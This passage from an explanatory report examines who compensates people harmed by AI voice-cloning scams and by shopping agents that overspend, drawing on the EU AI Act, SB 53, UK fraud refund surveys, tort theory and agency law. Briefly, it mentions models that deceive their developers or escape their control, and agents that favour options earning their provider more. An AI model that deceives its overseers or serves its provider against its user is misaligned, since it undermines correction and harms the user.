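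The law firm A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* says that for AI in financial services, only incidents involving fundamental rights require an additional report under the Act, because other EU rules already cover technical failures. A lender would have to report under the Act if its system refused people loans because of their ethnicity, but not if it only lost customers' money, which it might have to report under other rules.

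Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. Their developers have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office since August 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not change that duty. The deadlines run from two days for critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, rights or property, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Developers send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem, but here too the harmed person isn't told.

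### The rights to complain and to an explanation

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to believe that a company broke the Act complain to the national authority, even if they lost nothing. The authority takes the complaint into account when it decides what to inspect, but it doesn't have to rule on the case and can't award compensation under this article.

The mother in Lyon, for example, could complain that the voice-cloning service behind her scam call failed to mark its output as artificial, which the Act's transparency rules require. Even if she could identify the service, the complaint would not get her €4,000 back.

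Article 86 lets people ask a business or public body to explain what part AI played in a decision about them and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only if the organisation used a high-risk system from the Act's list, the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. In practice, people probably also can't use this right until December 2027.

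A man refused a loan by a credit-scoring system could use Article 86 to ask why, and the answer might give him grounds for a discrimination claim. A scam victim probably couldn't use it to ask why her bank's software let a payment through, because the list of systems it covers excludes those that detect financial fraud. The list doesn't include shopping agents either.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report gives the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the company's internal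 use of the model.

The definition is aimed at disasters. It covers deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Financial damage counts as catastrophic only if a single incident causes more than $1bn of it.

Members of the public can also send in reports, but doing so gives them no right to a reply or to sue. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and any penalty, up to $1m per violation, goes to the state. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymized yearly summary.

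### Public incident databases

Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Editors check each submission, which usually relies on a news story, and publish an entry that names the system, the companies allegedly involved and who was harmed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that uses software to find and group news reports from around the world. The European Commission wants its reporting under Article 73 to be consistent with the OECD's work, which may make Article 73 reports easier to compare with the OECD's records.

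Neither database offers the harmed person any redress. An entry might help her lawyer find other victims, or suggest that a company had reason to know about a fault before it harmed her. But a court would want better evidence than a press report. The next section covers research that has used such records to trace what happened after the harm.

Small losses seldom make the news, so they are hard to find in either collection. The AI Incident Database has an entry for the Air Canada chatbot, which cost a customer C$650, but newspapers around the world reported the tribunal ruling in that case. Few losses of that size lead to a ruling with such coverage.

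### One wrong ticket

Case B doesn't reach any of the mandatory thresholds.

| Rule | Why the $420 ticket doesn't count |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A shopping agent isn't a high-risk system, and $420 isn't serious harm |
| AI Act, Article 55 | The underlying model may be powerful enough, but the loss is far too small |
| SB 53 | It would take about 2.4 million such tickets in one incident to pass $1bn |

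The same fault may have affected other people. If an agent overspent by $270 for each of 10,000 customers, the total would be $2.7m. That might count as serious harm to property under Article 55, but it isn't clear whether a developer has to add small losses together, or whether money spent on a bad purchase is harm to property at all. Each customer would see one odd charge, so only the provider could see the pattern, and it has little reason to look for one.

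### Whether a report should lead to payment

In the US, reporting a fraud can sometimes help a victim recover money. When prosecutors seize a criminal's assets, victims can petition for a share, and an IC3 complaint is useful evidence of what they lost. According to ABC News, an October 2026 report by Democrats on Congress's Joint Economic Committee supports a bill that would create one central place for victims to report losses and seek help. This would spare people like Simon from trying several agencies in turn, but it wouldn't provide any new money to compensate them.

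For AI failures, the most ambitious version would make a company compensate everyone affected by an incident it reports. The difficulty is that companies would then have a good reason not to report. Suppose the provider in the example above would owe its customers $2.7m if it reported the fault, and there is a 10% chance that the authorities would find out anyway. If hiding it leads to the same compensation plus a fine F, reporting is cheaper only when:

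2.7 < 0.1 × (2.7 + F), with all sums in millions of dollars

The fine would have to be more than $24.3m. SB 53's maximum of $1m per violation is far below that. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model €15m or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which would be enough for a large developer but perhaps not for a small one. Companies also tend to write less candid reports if the other side can use them in court, which makes the reports less useful for learning what went wrong.

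A more modest rule would make the company tell the people affected. EU data protection law has required this since 2018. A company that suffers a data breach normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, and if the risk to individuals is high it must also notify them, so that they can decide whether to claim. Applied to AI agents, such a rule could require a provider that finds its software ignored spending limits to tell each customer which purchases were wrong and keep the logs. The man in case B would still have to make his claim, but he would have the provider's admission that the agent had failed. For the rule to cover him, its reporting threshold would have to be much lower than that of any present law.

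## What victims got back and how they fared

Banks' records cover only claims, so they leave out people who never make one. Surveys of victims fill part of that gap, and they also cover anxiety, shame and lost trust, which no refund scheme measures. For people harmed by AI systems when no fraudster was involved, the closest evidence is a study of incidents that reached the news.

### Who gets a refund

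The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) covers 506 people who said in August 2025 that they had sent money to a fraudster since November 2024, which was soon after the refund rule began. Of these, 58% got at least some of it back, including 39% who got all of it, while another 39% got nothing. In the regulator's earlier *APP Fraud Survey* (2024), from July 2024, 53% of people who had been victims in the previous five years had got something back.

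The increase fits the rise from 54% to 65% in the share of losses that firms return, but the two surveys are hard to compare. In the first, people had to recall events up to five years old, and some joined through an open link that the regulator shared with its contacts.

Both surveys also rely on people to judge whether they were victims of APP fraud, and some probably got it wrong. In 2025, 56% of victims told their bank and 71% of those got money back, which is about 40% of all victims. Another 18% of victims must have got refunds without telling their bank. Some mentioned a credit card company or PayPal, so they may not have paid by bank transfer.

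Among victims who got no refund, 49% had never tried to get one. The Payment Systems Regulator (2025) applied this figure to all victims when it announced the results, but the people who didn't try were only about a fifth of the sample. Of those who didn't try, 46% said they hadn't realised they could get the money back, 36% said the sum was too small, and 32% thought the fraud was their own fault.

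Many victims would have gained little by claiming. A third of all victims lost less than £50, and the £100 excess can cancel out a refund that small. But people with larger losses may also have missed out, because only 24% of victims had heard of the refund policy. Awareness among all adults was 23%, so being scammed seems to have taught very few people about their rights.

Refunds are also uneven between groups. The Home Office's *Experiences of victims of fraud and cyber crime* (2025) draws on 2019 interviews with 2,450 people who had reported to Action Fraud, then the police reporting service. Victims in higher social grades lost £8,527 on average and recovered 25% of it, while those in lower grades lost £4,161 and recovered 9%. The Home Office suggests that poorer victims may be less well equipped to seek a refund, though the two groups may also have suffered different kinds of fraud.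 Which?'s *Fraud victims with mental health issues less likely to be reimbursed* reports that people with existing mental health problems were twice as likely as others to say they hadn't told their bank because of a bad experience the last time.

According to PYMNTS's *42% of Scam Victims Who Report to Banks Recover Every Dollar* (2026), US victims who report to their bank are 22 percentage points more likely to recover all their money than those who report elsewhere. The figures probably come from PYMNTS's *Fraud's Loyalty Tax* (2026), a survey of 9,524 American consumers. The 42% is surprisingly close to the British rate for victims who told their bank, which is about 50% based on the regulator's sample sizes. American banks rarely owe refunds for payments customers made themselves, but the survey may also count thefts of card details, which banks do refund. The 22-point gap doesn't show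 that reporting to a bank would have helped the other victims, since someone who paid in cryptocurrency has less reason to contact one.

### Banks and platforms

In 2025, 77% of victims who reported a scam to their bank were satisfied with how it handled the report, compared with 45% of those who reported to the online platform where the scam took place. Another 29% of those who reported to a platform were dissatisfied. In the 2024 survey, two in five were "very dissatisfied".

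Victims' satisfaction with their bank may depend more on refunds than on customer service. Among victims who got a full refund after reporting to their bank, 74% were very satisfied with it, compared with 48% of everyone who reported to their bank. In 2025, getting the money back was the top priority for 68% of victims, while 17% most wanted the advert or post taken down, so a platform that removes a scam advert within the hour still hasn't done what most victims want.

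### Losses over £1,000

The woman in case A lost £4,000, more than most victims lose. Only about 15% of victims in 2025 had lost £1,000 or more. In 2024, victims who lost over £1,000 fared worse than victims overall. Among them, 63% said they had felt too embarrassed to tell friends and family, compared with 36% of all victims. The fraud had left 59% financially worse off, compared with 25% of all victims, and 27% said it had affected their finances significantly, compared with 8%.

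The 2024 figures for large losses come from only 78 people, so the true percentages could easily be ten points higher or lower. In 2025, 47% of 86 victims with large losses said they were financially worse off, compared with 59% in 2024. One would hope for a fall after the refund rule, but the samples are too small to rule out chance.

Embarrassment can also cost a victim money. Someone who hides a scam from her family can't get their help with the claim or learn from them that the ombudsman exists. She may also report the scam later, when less of the money is left to freeze.

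### Health and trust

In the Home Office survey, 73% of victims had felt stressed, 63% had felt anxious, 18% had become depressed, and 3% had had suicidal thoughts. Of those who had become depressed, 39% still were when interviewed 9 to 22 months after reporting the fraud. These figures probably overstate the harm to a typical victim, because people who are little affected by a fraud are less likely to report it.

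The amount a victim loses is a poor guide to the harm. One victim who lost £75 had to borrow money for food, while another who lost £40,000 still had savings and felt no lasting effect. Jacques (2024), *Emotional toll on fraud victims worse than financial impact, research shows*, reports on interviews and focus groups with over 90 people, in which victims who had lost tens of thousands of pounds still found the emotional effect worse than the financial one.

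Which?'s *Scams and Subjective Wellbeing* estimates the monetary value of this harm, using 17,186 responses to the Crime Survey for England and Wales from 2017 to 2020. After allowing for other differences between people, fraud victims rated their life satisfaction 0.17 points lower than non-victims on a scale of 0 to 10. The effect was similar for online and offline scams. Using a method from government guidance, Which? values it at £2,509 per victim. Victims who lost money lost about £600 on average.

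People who were already unhappy or lonely may be easier to defraud, so some of the 0.17-point shortfall may have existed without the fraud. Most of the research has the same problem. Bai, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, reviewed 21 studies and found that victims had more anxiety, depression and shame than other people, but most of the studies questioned people only once or relied on interviews. One exception followed people in China over time and found that those who were defrauded trusted others less afterwards.

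Bai and colleagues conclude that the distress depends more on manipulation and betrayal than on the money. If so, a scam that uses a relative's voice might be especially upsetting. But the son in case A did nothing wrong, so his mother may recover faster than someone who discovers that a partner of two years never existed. None of the 21 studies lists AI-made deception as the type of fraud it examined.

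### Whether a refund reduces the distress

The 2024 survey compared 258 victims who had got all or some of their money back with 219 who had got none.

| What victims said | Refunded | Not refunded |
|---|---|---|
| Too embarrassed to tell friends and family | 29% | 51% |
| More withdrawn from others | 3% | 11% |
| Feel less safe | 16% | 22% |
| Anxious or depressed | 19% | 23% |
| Trust other people less | 48% | 52% |

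The difference in embarrassment is too large to be chance. The differences in anxiety and in trust in other people are only four points each, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. A refund therefore seems to be associated with less embarrassment, but not clearly with less anxiety. UK Finance argues that reimbursement doesn't remove the psychological harm. Victims partly agree, as only 51% in the 2025 survey said they would consider the fraud resolved if they got all their money back.

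Even the difference in embarrassment may not be an effect of the refund. Among victims who never tried to get their money back, 26% said they had felt embarrassed, so embarrassment can keep people from getting a refund as well as result from not getting one.

A better test would compare people who paid a fraudster shortly before the refund rule began in October 2024 with people who paid shortly after. Researchers could study customers of the banks that had not signed the old voluntary code, where refunds rose most, and question both groups the same number of months after they paid. A victim's shame does not affect whether she paid before or after that date, so a difference in distress would be much better evidence that refunds help.

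Making a claim may also cause stress. Bai and colleagues note that victims can find complex procedures, delays and dismissive replies hard to bear, and that few researchers have studied this. A refund within five days might help a victim more than the same sum after a year-long ombudsman case.

### Victims who lose money again

About one in ten people in the Home Office survey had suffered another fraud or cybercrime since reporting the first. In the Which? analysis of the Crime Survey, 6.4% of people had been victims of fraud in the past year. At that rate, one would expect around 8% of ordinary people to become victims over the 9 to 22 months in the Home Office study. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ, but it suggests that most past victims are not at much greater risk than anyone else.

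The average may not reflect a smaller group whom criminals target repeatedly. In a recovery scam, a fraudster offers to get a victim's lost money back for a fee, as happened to the widower Simon. British police record this as a separate type of fraud, but the Home Office gives no figures for it. Bai and colleagues found that distress lasts longer in repeat victims.

Victims without a refund are probably the easiest targets for recovery fraud, because they are still looking for help. In Britain, victims can use the bank and the ombudsman for free, so a stranger who calls them offering help for an upfront fee is very likely a fraudster. A prompt refund might prevent some of these second losses, but these studies didn't test that. In the 2024 survey, 65% of victims with refunds said the experience had made them more vigilant, compared with 46% of those without.

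### What follows publicised AI failures

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, studied 1,060 incidents recorded before December 2024 in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI failures and controversies that volunteers compile mainly from news reports. The researchers read through the incidents and picked out 671 that had led to more than words, such as a refund or a redesign. They drew up a list of ten kinds of response from 200 of those. They then had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, read each incident's summary and linked articles and mark which responses had occurred and who had made them.

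| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by whoever caused the harm, including denials | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17% |
| Content removed or product recalled | 121 | 11% |
| Fine, criminal charge or dismissal | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the AI system | 112 | 11% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| Change in law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
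| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% |

Victims received compensation in 65 incidents (6.13%), and AI corporations paid it in 53 of them. The study counts any company that develops, deploys or sells AI as an AI corporation, so an airline with a chatbot would qualify. The payments range from €3,800 to $10.5m. A Milan court ordered Google to pay the smaller sum to an entrepreneur over Google's autocomplete suggestions, and a background-check company paid the larger sum over inaccurate reports.

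The 6.13% figure is too precise. Xiao and colleagues checked the model's coding of compensation against human judgement in 20 incidents, and the model was right in 16. If all four errors were recorded payments that were never made, and the error rate was the same throughout, about 39 of the 65 cases would be real. If all four were payments the model missed, the true number would be about 108. The share would therefore be between 4% and 10%, and a test of 20 incidents can't narrow that range much further.

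The share also doesn't measure a victim's chance of getting paid, because each incident counts once, whether it harmed one person or a million, and some harms, such as a racist photo filter, involve no sum to refund. Some lawsuits were still running when the researchers collected the data, so payments may have followed later. The repository also misses private settlements and refunds.

The study shows that public records of AI failures rarely include a payment to the people harmed, and much more often include a statement from the company. It offers almost no guidance on shopping agents, because few people were using them before December 2024.

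### Which records would answer the question

None of these surveys compares victims of AI-made deception with other fraud victims. The FBI and Report Fraud publish the number of complaints that mention AI and the losses involved, but not how much those victims recovered.

The regulator's survey is too small to fill this gap. Researchers would need almost 400 people in each group to detect a difference of ten percentage points in the share of victims who get a refund, such as 58% against 48%. Only about 55 of the survey's 506 victims in 2025 had fallen for any kind of family or friend impersonation, with or without AI.

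The 956 reports to Report Fraud that mentioned AI in 2025/26 would be enough to compare refunds if police could link them, with the victims' consent, to the banks' refund records. Most of them concern investment fraud, so the fair comparison is with other investment fraud victims who lost similar sums. Banks could also record on each claim whether AI was confirmed, suspected or not apparent, and the evidence for this. Without the evidence, the comparison would partly measure how well victims spot fakes.

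For agent errors, the provider would need to record what the customer asked for, what the agent did, how much money was lost, whom the customer asked for a refund, what they got and how long it took. It would also need to publish the total number of purchases, so that others could calculate the share that led to complaints. Card networks could help by creating a dispute code for purchases by agents. The records should include customers who gave up partway, since a refund rate based only on those who persisted would overstate the chance of getting money back.

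## Who should bear the loss

Better records would show what victims get back, but not who ought to pay. Lawyers and economists have debated who should bear the cost of accidents since long before AI, and their answers apply fairly well to scams and to mistakes by shopping agents.

### Fault, prevention and spreading

Under the fault principle, whoever caused the harm by acting wrongly pays for it, and if nobody did wrong the victim bears the loss. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand reduced the idea to a formula, under which a person is negligent if preventing the accident would have cost less than the loss multiplied by its probability. But somebody has to investigate each case, and victims can rarely see what happened inside the firms they accuse. This is the main weakness of the Australian scheme.

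Guido Calabresi, an American law professor who later became a judge, wanted to replace much of this with a simpler rule. The loss should go to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could prevent such losses at the lowest cost, whether or not it was at fault. Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* explains that he wanted to keep down the total of three costs: accidents and their prevention, the hardship of people bearing losses alone, and running the system. A court would only have to decide which side was "in the best position to make the cost-benefit analysis" and act on it.

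Spreading a loss is a separate aim. A loss of £4,000 could leave one person short of money for a year, but a bank that passes it on to a million customers charges each of them less than a penny. A company that pays for harm and raises its prices to cover the cost is in effect selling its customers insurance.

Pardolesi and Tassone describe a 2003 case from Venice in which the court applied all of these ideas. A girl fell against a glass wall in her school gym and was badly hurt. The court found the authorities negligent because they fitted unbreakable glass only after the accident. It added that they were best placed to control the risk and could spread the cost through insurance or higher charges.

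Preventing losses at the lowest cost can still be unfair. Geistfeld (2014), in *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*, quotes Calabresi calling justice a "veto or constraint" on what society may do to cut costs. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, offers a test of fairness based on the risks the two sides imposed on each other, regardless of cost. The woman in case A has a strong claim against almost everyone under that test, because she exposed nobody to risk by answering her phone. However, the test doesn't determine which of them should pay.

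### What a share of the loss makes a firm do

Calabresi's rule works only if bearing the loss gives a party a reason to prevent it. Suppose a party bears a share s of a loss L, and can take a precaution that costs c and cuts the chance of the loss by d. The precaution pays for itself only if:

s × d × L > c

In this hypothetical example, each scam causes a £2,000 loss, and a check costing £0.60 per payment prevents an average of one scam per 2,000 payments. The check therefore saves an average of £1.00 per payment, so society gains from it. A bank that bears the whole loss will buy the check, but one that bears half won't, because it would spend £0.60 to save £0.50. The bank would have to bear more than 60% of the loss for the check to save it money.

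Although that seems to count against Britain's 50:50 split between sending and receiving banks, the receiving firms with the worst records cut their incoming fraud by more than half after the split began. The formula can also explain this. Receiving firms used to pay none of the refunds, so precautions saved them no refund money. Paying half makes it worth buying any precaution that costs less than 50p for each £1 of loss it prevents. The split still gives them no financial reason to buy precautions that cost between 50p and £1, and nobody has measured how many of those there are.

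In practice, receiving firms bear about a third of confirmed losses on average, not half, because firms refund about 65% of those losses. Receiving firms still responded, which suggests that they had plenty of cheap precautions available or that refunds were not their only reason to act. Firms also told Frontier Economics that they wanted to protect customers, keep customers' trust and save the cost of handling claims.

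Moving the whole loss to the receiving bank wouldn't solve the problem. The shares of a single loss can't add up to more than 100%, so the sending bank would bear none of it and have no financial reason to check anything.

In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) find a related problem, which they call a tragedy of common safety, when either of two parties could prevent an accident and neither knows the other's costs. Each party's care also protects the other from liability, so both are tempted to rely on the other and take too little care. Fines avoid this problem because a firm that breaks a rule pays whether or not anyone gets hurt. But the paper's comparison assumes an ideal regulator, and a real one may set the wrong rule or listen too much to the firms it supervises.

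Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa also consider making the parties share the cost of precautions as well as the loss. If two banks split the £0.60 check, each pays £0.30 to save £0.50, so both want it. A shared fraud database would work the same way. Frontier found that sharing fraud data is valuable only once many firms join, that small firms may pay more than they gain, and that efforts to make it compulsory have stalled.

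In theory, a scheme that pays only after a breach of duty can do better than an equal split. If a firm that skips a required check must pay for every loss the check would have prevented, it will buy the check. But if only half of the victims can prove the breach, the firm expects to pay for only half of those losses, and the £0.60 check again costs the firm more than it saves.

### Who could have stopped the cloned voice

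The woman in case A seems to have been the person who could most easily have prevented the loss. Ringing her son's usual number would have taken a minute and saved £4,000. Leaving the loss with her would also cost nothing to administer.

The threat of a loss only influences people who think they might suffer one. The victim who was sure she was talking to her son put the chance of a scam at roughly zero, so having to bear part of the loss would not have made her more careful. Before the refund rule, customers of many banks got back very little and still paid criminals. The argument for making customers bear some of the loss is stronger for small purchases from strangers, where buyers have time to think, and the £100 excess already makes them do so.

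Her bank had more information. It could see an unusually large payment to a new account, and the receiving bank could see how that account normally behaved. Both banks can spread the loss among their customers. Their best objection is that the criminal has already convinced the customer by the time the payment reaches them, and that a rule that charges only banks does nothing about the firms that carried the advert or the call.

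Smaller payment firms also find refunds harder to absorb. Frontier found one firm whose refund costs had risen by an amount equal to 2.6% of its revenue. An increase of that size relative to revenue might reduce a typical bank's return on equity from 12.5% to about 11.7%. This would hurt the bank but hardly ruin it, although it might do much more harm to a young firm with thin profits.

The case for charging online platforms is that one check on an advertiser can protect everyone who would have seen the advert, and that the platform earns money from running it. How much they should pay depends heavily on whether one counts scams or money lost. Scams that start on online platforms make up 69% of British scams but only 30% of the money lost, according to Payment Systems Regulator figures cited by Frontier. Those that start by call or text make up 12% of scams and 31% of the money lost, so their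 average loss is about six times that of scams that start online.

A platform can argue that it never sees the payment. A scam might start with an advert on one service, move to private messages on another and end with a phone call, so it is hard to say which company should pay. Platforms that feared having to pay refunds would also take down more honest posts than they do now. These are good arguments against making a platform refund every scam that began there, but they are much weaker when the platform had been told about the advert and left it up, or had never checked who was paying for it.

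Telecoms companies can block calls that display a false number and texts that carry a bank's name without permission. These measures would not have helped the woman in Manchester, whose call came from an unknown number that may well have been genuine. Only the voice was false, and to detect that, the phone company would have had to listen to her conversation. Most people would surely object to that, which is the best reason to limit these companies' liability to faults they can find without listening.

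The remaining candidate is the developer of the voice-cloning tool, which could require proof of the speaker's consent, mark the output as synthetic and keep records of who made what. It also created a risk for people who never used its product, so Fletcher's test favours holding it liable. But victims almost never know which tool the criminal used. If a developer can expect one claim in a thousand to reach it, its effective share of each loss is 0.001, and it would spend no more than a tenth of a penny to prevent £1 of loss. Criminals can also use freely available software with no company behind it. Duties backed by fines would work better for developers than liability for refunds, because a regulator can test whether a tool asks for the speaker's consent without waiting for a victim to trace the tool.

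### Who could have stopped the $420 purchase

The agent in case B got both the price and the refund condition wrong.

Several parties could have prevented the overspending. The man could have given the agent a card with a $150 limit, if his bank offered one. The issuer could have refused the payment if it had received his mandate with the request. But he bought the agent to avoid supervising each purchase, and the issuer didn't choose the agent. If issuers had to refund every mistake an agent made, all cardholders would pay for the minority who use agents.

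A mistake about the refund condition is harder to catch. A card limit does not help, and the issuer sees only the amount and the seller. The airline could publish its fare conditions in a form that software can read reliably, and perhaps ask the agent to confirm them. But an airline that has described its fare correctly has a very strong case against paying for someone else's misreading. If sellers had to pay for such errors, many would block agents.

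The deployer could have caught both mistakes, because its software had access to the instructions and the checkout page at the same time. Assume that comparing them costs one cent per purchase and prevents a $270 overspend once in every 2,000 purchases. The check then prevents an average loss of 13.5 cents per purchase, so a deployer that bore only about 7% of the loss would still have reason to run it. The terms of many agents currently leave the deployer with little or none of the loss.

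The deployer is the most sensible party to charge for the man's loss. It may have built its service on a model it can't inspect or repair, but it can compare two prices without understanding the model. A deployer can also object that very cautious agents would ask for permission so often that nobody would want them, but confirming a purchase is a small annoyance compared with losing $420. I would make an exception where the instructions were unclear, since no check can compare a purchase with a wish the user never expressed.

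The developer could reduce errors for every deployer at once by training the model to respect limits. But it never saw the man's request and can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Unlike the man, the deployer can negotiate with the developer over who pays. If one company is both developer and deployer, there is no need to divide the loss between the two roles.

Deciding who should bear the loss quickly gets harder when more companies are involved. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a hospital's AI tool mistakes a patient's cancer for something harmless. The fault might lie with the algorithm's developer, the manufacturer that built it into a device, the hospital that relied on it, or the supplier whose images under-represented some patients. Kumar and colleagues point out that product liability law assumes these roles can be told apart.

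### Who answers for software that exceeds its authority

The law of agency covers people, such as brokers and company directors, who act for someone else, known as the principal. If a human travel agent had bought the same $420 ticket, the man might still have had to pay the airline, because it could reasonably believe that the travel agent had his permission. But he could then have claimed his loss from the travel agent, who is normally liable for exceeding a client's instructions, even by honest mistake. Similarly, the company that had to pay for its pilot's unauthorised fuel could in principle claim its loss from him.

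Software can spend a principal's money, but it has none of its own and no court can order it to pay. The leading American restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The man therefore owes the airline for what his agent did, but he lacks the protection agency law normally gives a principal, because he has nobody to claim from.

The company that provides the agent is the obvious candidate to fill the gap. It takes the instructions, runs the software on its own servers and often charges a fee, much as a travel agency does. Treating the company as his legal agent would help the man, because he would only have to show what he asked for and what the software bought. Under the ordinary British rule on services, he would instead have to show that the company had failed to use reasonable care and skill. Coyle adds in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys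 the Wrong Thing* that the usual remedies for poor service, such as doing the job again or reducing the price, are often inadequate for a purchase that nobody can reverse. A price reduction is also worth nothing if the agent was free.

Agency law would also give providers some protection. An agent who reasonably misunderstands an unclear instruction usually still has authority, so an AI agent told to buy a ticket "under $150" might have authority to buy one that costs $149 before tax.

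Human agents also owe their principals loyalty, and must not secretly serve someone else. Coyle discusses an AI agent that chooses a more expensive subscription than its user wanted. This will usually be poor performance, not fraud. But the provider may have made a fraudulent misrepresentation if it knows that its system tends to favour options that earn the provider more, and still presents the upgrade as what the user asked for. A duty of loyalty would be simpler to enforce, because the user would not have to prove dishonesty.

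A company that advertises an assistant that will do the shopping has offered to do a job, so it isn't comparable to a calculator company, which nobody blames for a customer's bad tax return. Providers will argue that they too only sell a tool. That seems fair when someone downloads a free model and runs it on a laptop, since no company took on the job of shopping for that person. Courts have not yet settled the question, and the terms of most agents are written to favour the provider.

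Lawmakers could also change what the customer owes the seller or the bank. Under American law, an agent's apparent authority can make a credit card charge authorized, but not a debit card charge. In *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems*, Gillette and Walt (2008) find the reason for this difference unclear and suggest that people might prefer a short menu of payment methods with different default rules. A bank could then offer a card for AI agents that covers their errors for a higher fee, though customers would have to understand the choice.

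### Who is able to act, and who can be made to

Legal responsibility doesn't help much if the responsible company can't fix the problem. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, study AI supply chains, the networks of companies that supply the models, data and services behind an AI product. They distinguish four responses to harm. Recourse stops the harm, repair returns the victim to the position they were in before it, reparation compensates the victim, and prevention acts before any harm occurs. Each response has to be technically and legally possible, and the necessary parties have to agree to it or face enough pressure to accept it.

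Their example is an invented hospital system. One company's software turns doctors' speech into patient records, and another's uses the records to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An update makes the speech software worse at recognizing some medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The sepsis warnings become less reliable, and several hospitals drop that product, although its maker changed nothing and may not know the speech company exists.

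Who can correct a fault depends on the market. If one firm owns the whole chain, it can trace and repair the fault, but it has little reason to admit it or pay for it. In a market of many small firms, a hospital can easily switch to another sepsis product, but the new one may rely on the same faulty records. Hopkins and colleagues based this analysis on theory and did not study real disputes, so it can help analyze a problem but is not evidence of what happens in practice.

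Applied to the $420 ticket, the two conditions point to different companies for different remedies.

| Response | Who is able to do it | Who can be made to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse: stop the agent buying again | The man, by removing its access to his card | Nobody else needs to agree |
| Repair: cancel the ticket | The airline | The airline, if the 24-hour rule applies |
| Reparation: pay for the loss | Any of the companies | American Express under its announced terms, otherwise perhaps the deployer after a lawsuit |
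| Prevention: block purchases outside the instructions | The deployer, and the developer in part | Probably nobody yet, unless a regulator acts |

The gap is in the last row, where the deployer could prevent the error most cheaply but no one has much power to make it do so. A large provider won't worry about losing one customer over $420. Deployers may have similarly little power over developers. Hopkins and colleagues note that a few big model companies can impose terms that disclaim responsibility, so a small deployer that compensates its customer may be unable to recover anything from the developer.

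### Insurance and compensation funds

Insurance spreads losses without anyone having to decide who was at fault. A user could buy it, a deployer could include it in the subscription, or a card company could offer it, as American Express proposes to do. If insurers charge more to deployers whose agents make more mistakes, they also give deployers a reason to prevent mistakes.

Insurance works best when losses are independent of each other. If 100,000 people use an agent, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of a $270 error, the insurer expects about 100 claims costing $27,000, or 27 cents per user. Even a bad year would cost it perhaps $35,000. If the errors instead come from a faulty update that hits every user at once, but happens only once in 1,000 years on average, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer owes $27m in the year it happens. *Assessing the Insurance Role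 of Tort Liability After Calabresi* lists such correlated risks, along with catastrophic losses and high transaction costs, among the things that affect how well liability works as insurance. Agents that share a model are likely to share its mistakes, so an insurer would probably want a cap on its total payout.

A compensation fund is useful where the responsible party has vanished or can't pay. British motor insurers pay for a body that compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. New Zealand went further in the 1970s and set up a state scheme that compensates people for accidental injuries regardless of fault. Like an untraced driver, the maker of a voice-cloning tool used by a criminal can be hard to identify. A fund could also help victims whom refund rules exclude, such as those who sent money abroad.

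Someone has to pay into the fund, and platforms could contribute according to their share of either the money lost to scams that start with them or the number of scams. British firms returned £320m to personal victims of APP fraud in 2025. Platforms would have paid about £96m of that based on money lost, or about £221m based on the number of scams. Money lost seems the better basis, because the fund reimburses victims for the money they lose.

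A flat levy would give companies little incentive to prevent fraud. A platform that pays 10% of the levy saves only 10p when it prevents £1 of fraud, because the other contributors save the rest. Each company's share would need to rise and fall with its record on fraud, which requires reliable data on where scams begin. The Payment Systems Regulator's promised figures on platforms would provide some of this data.

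### Paying first and paying in the end

People arguing over who should pay often confuse who should reimburse the victim now with who should ultimately bear the loss. The company that reimburses the victim should be easy to find, able to pay and used to handling claims. The loss should ultimately fall on the company that could have prevented it cheaply, which will often be a different one.

For scams, the victim's bank is best placed to pay first, because she already has an account there and it can check the payment the same day. Banks object that others caused the problem. That is a reason to let them recover money from those others, as British banks do from receiving banks and EU banks will be able to do from some platforms, but not a good reason to keep the victim waiting. Paying first needn't be expensive to run, either. Frontier estimates that the UK rule adds £13m to £14m a year in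 administration and reporting, or under £50 per claim made.

If it costs a bank £200 in staff time to prove that a platform ignored a warning, the bank will try to recover a refund of £3,900 but not one of £90. Small claims therefore need a fixed formula or a levy, and only large ones justify case-by-case disputes.

Card issuers could pay first when an agent makes an error, since, as Coyle notes, they already carry the short-term risk on disputed credit card charges. *Private Disordering*, a study of how card networks divide fraud losses, defends the American caps on consumers' share. But issuers have no way to pass the cost of an agent's error on to the deployer. Card networks could create one in their rules, which already let issuers claim from sellers. Visa's rule instead makes the cardholder responsible for a registered agent.

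Kumar and colleagues suggest looking at an American doctrine that makes every company in a product's chain of distribution liable to the consumer. The man could then claim the whole sum from whichever company was easiest to reach, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. A small deployer might fairly object that it would end up paying for a giant developer's mistake. The law could prevent this by barring developers from excluding liability for their share in contracts with deployers. Otherwise a deployer's only protection is to choose a different developer next time, which helps only if a good one exists.
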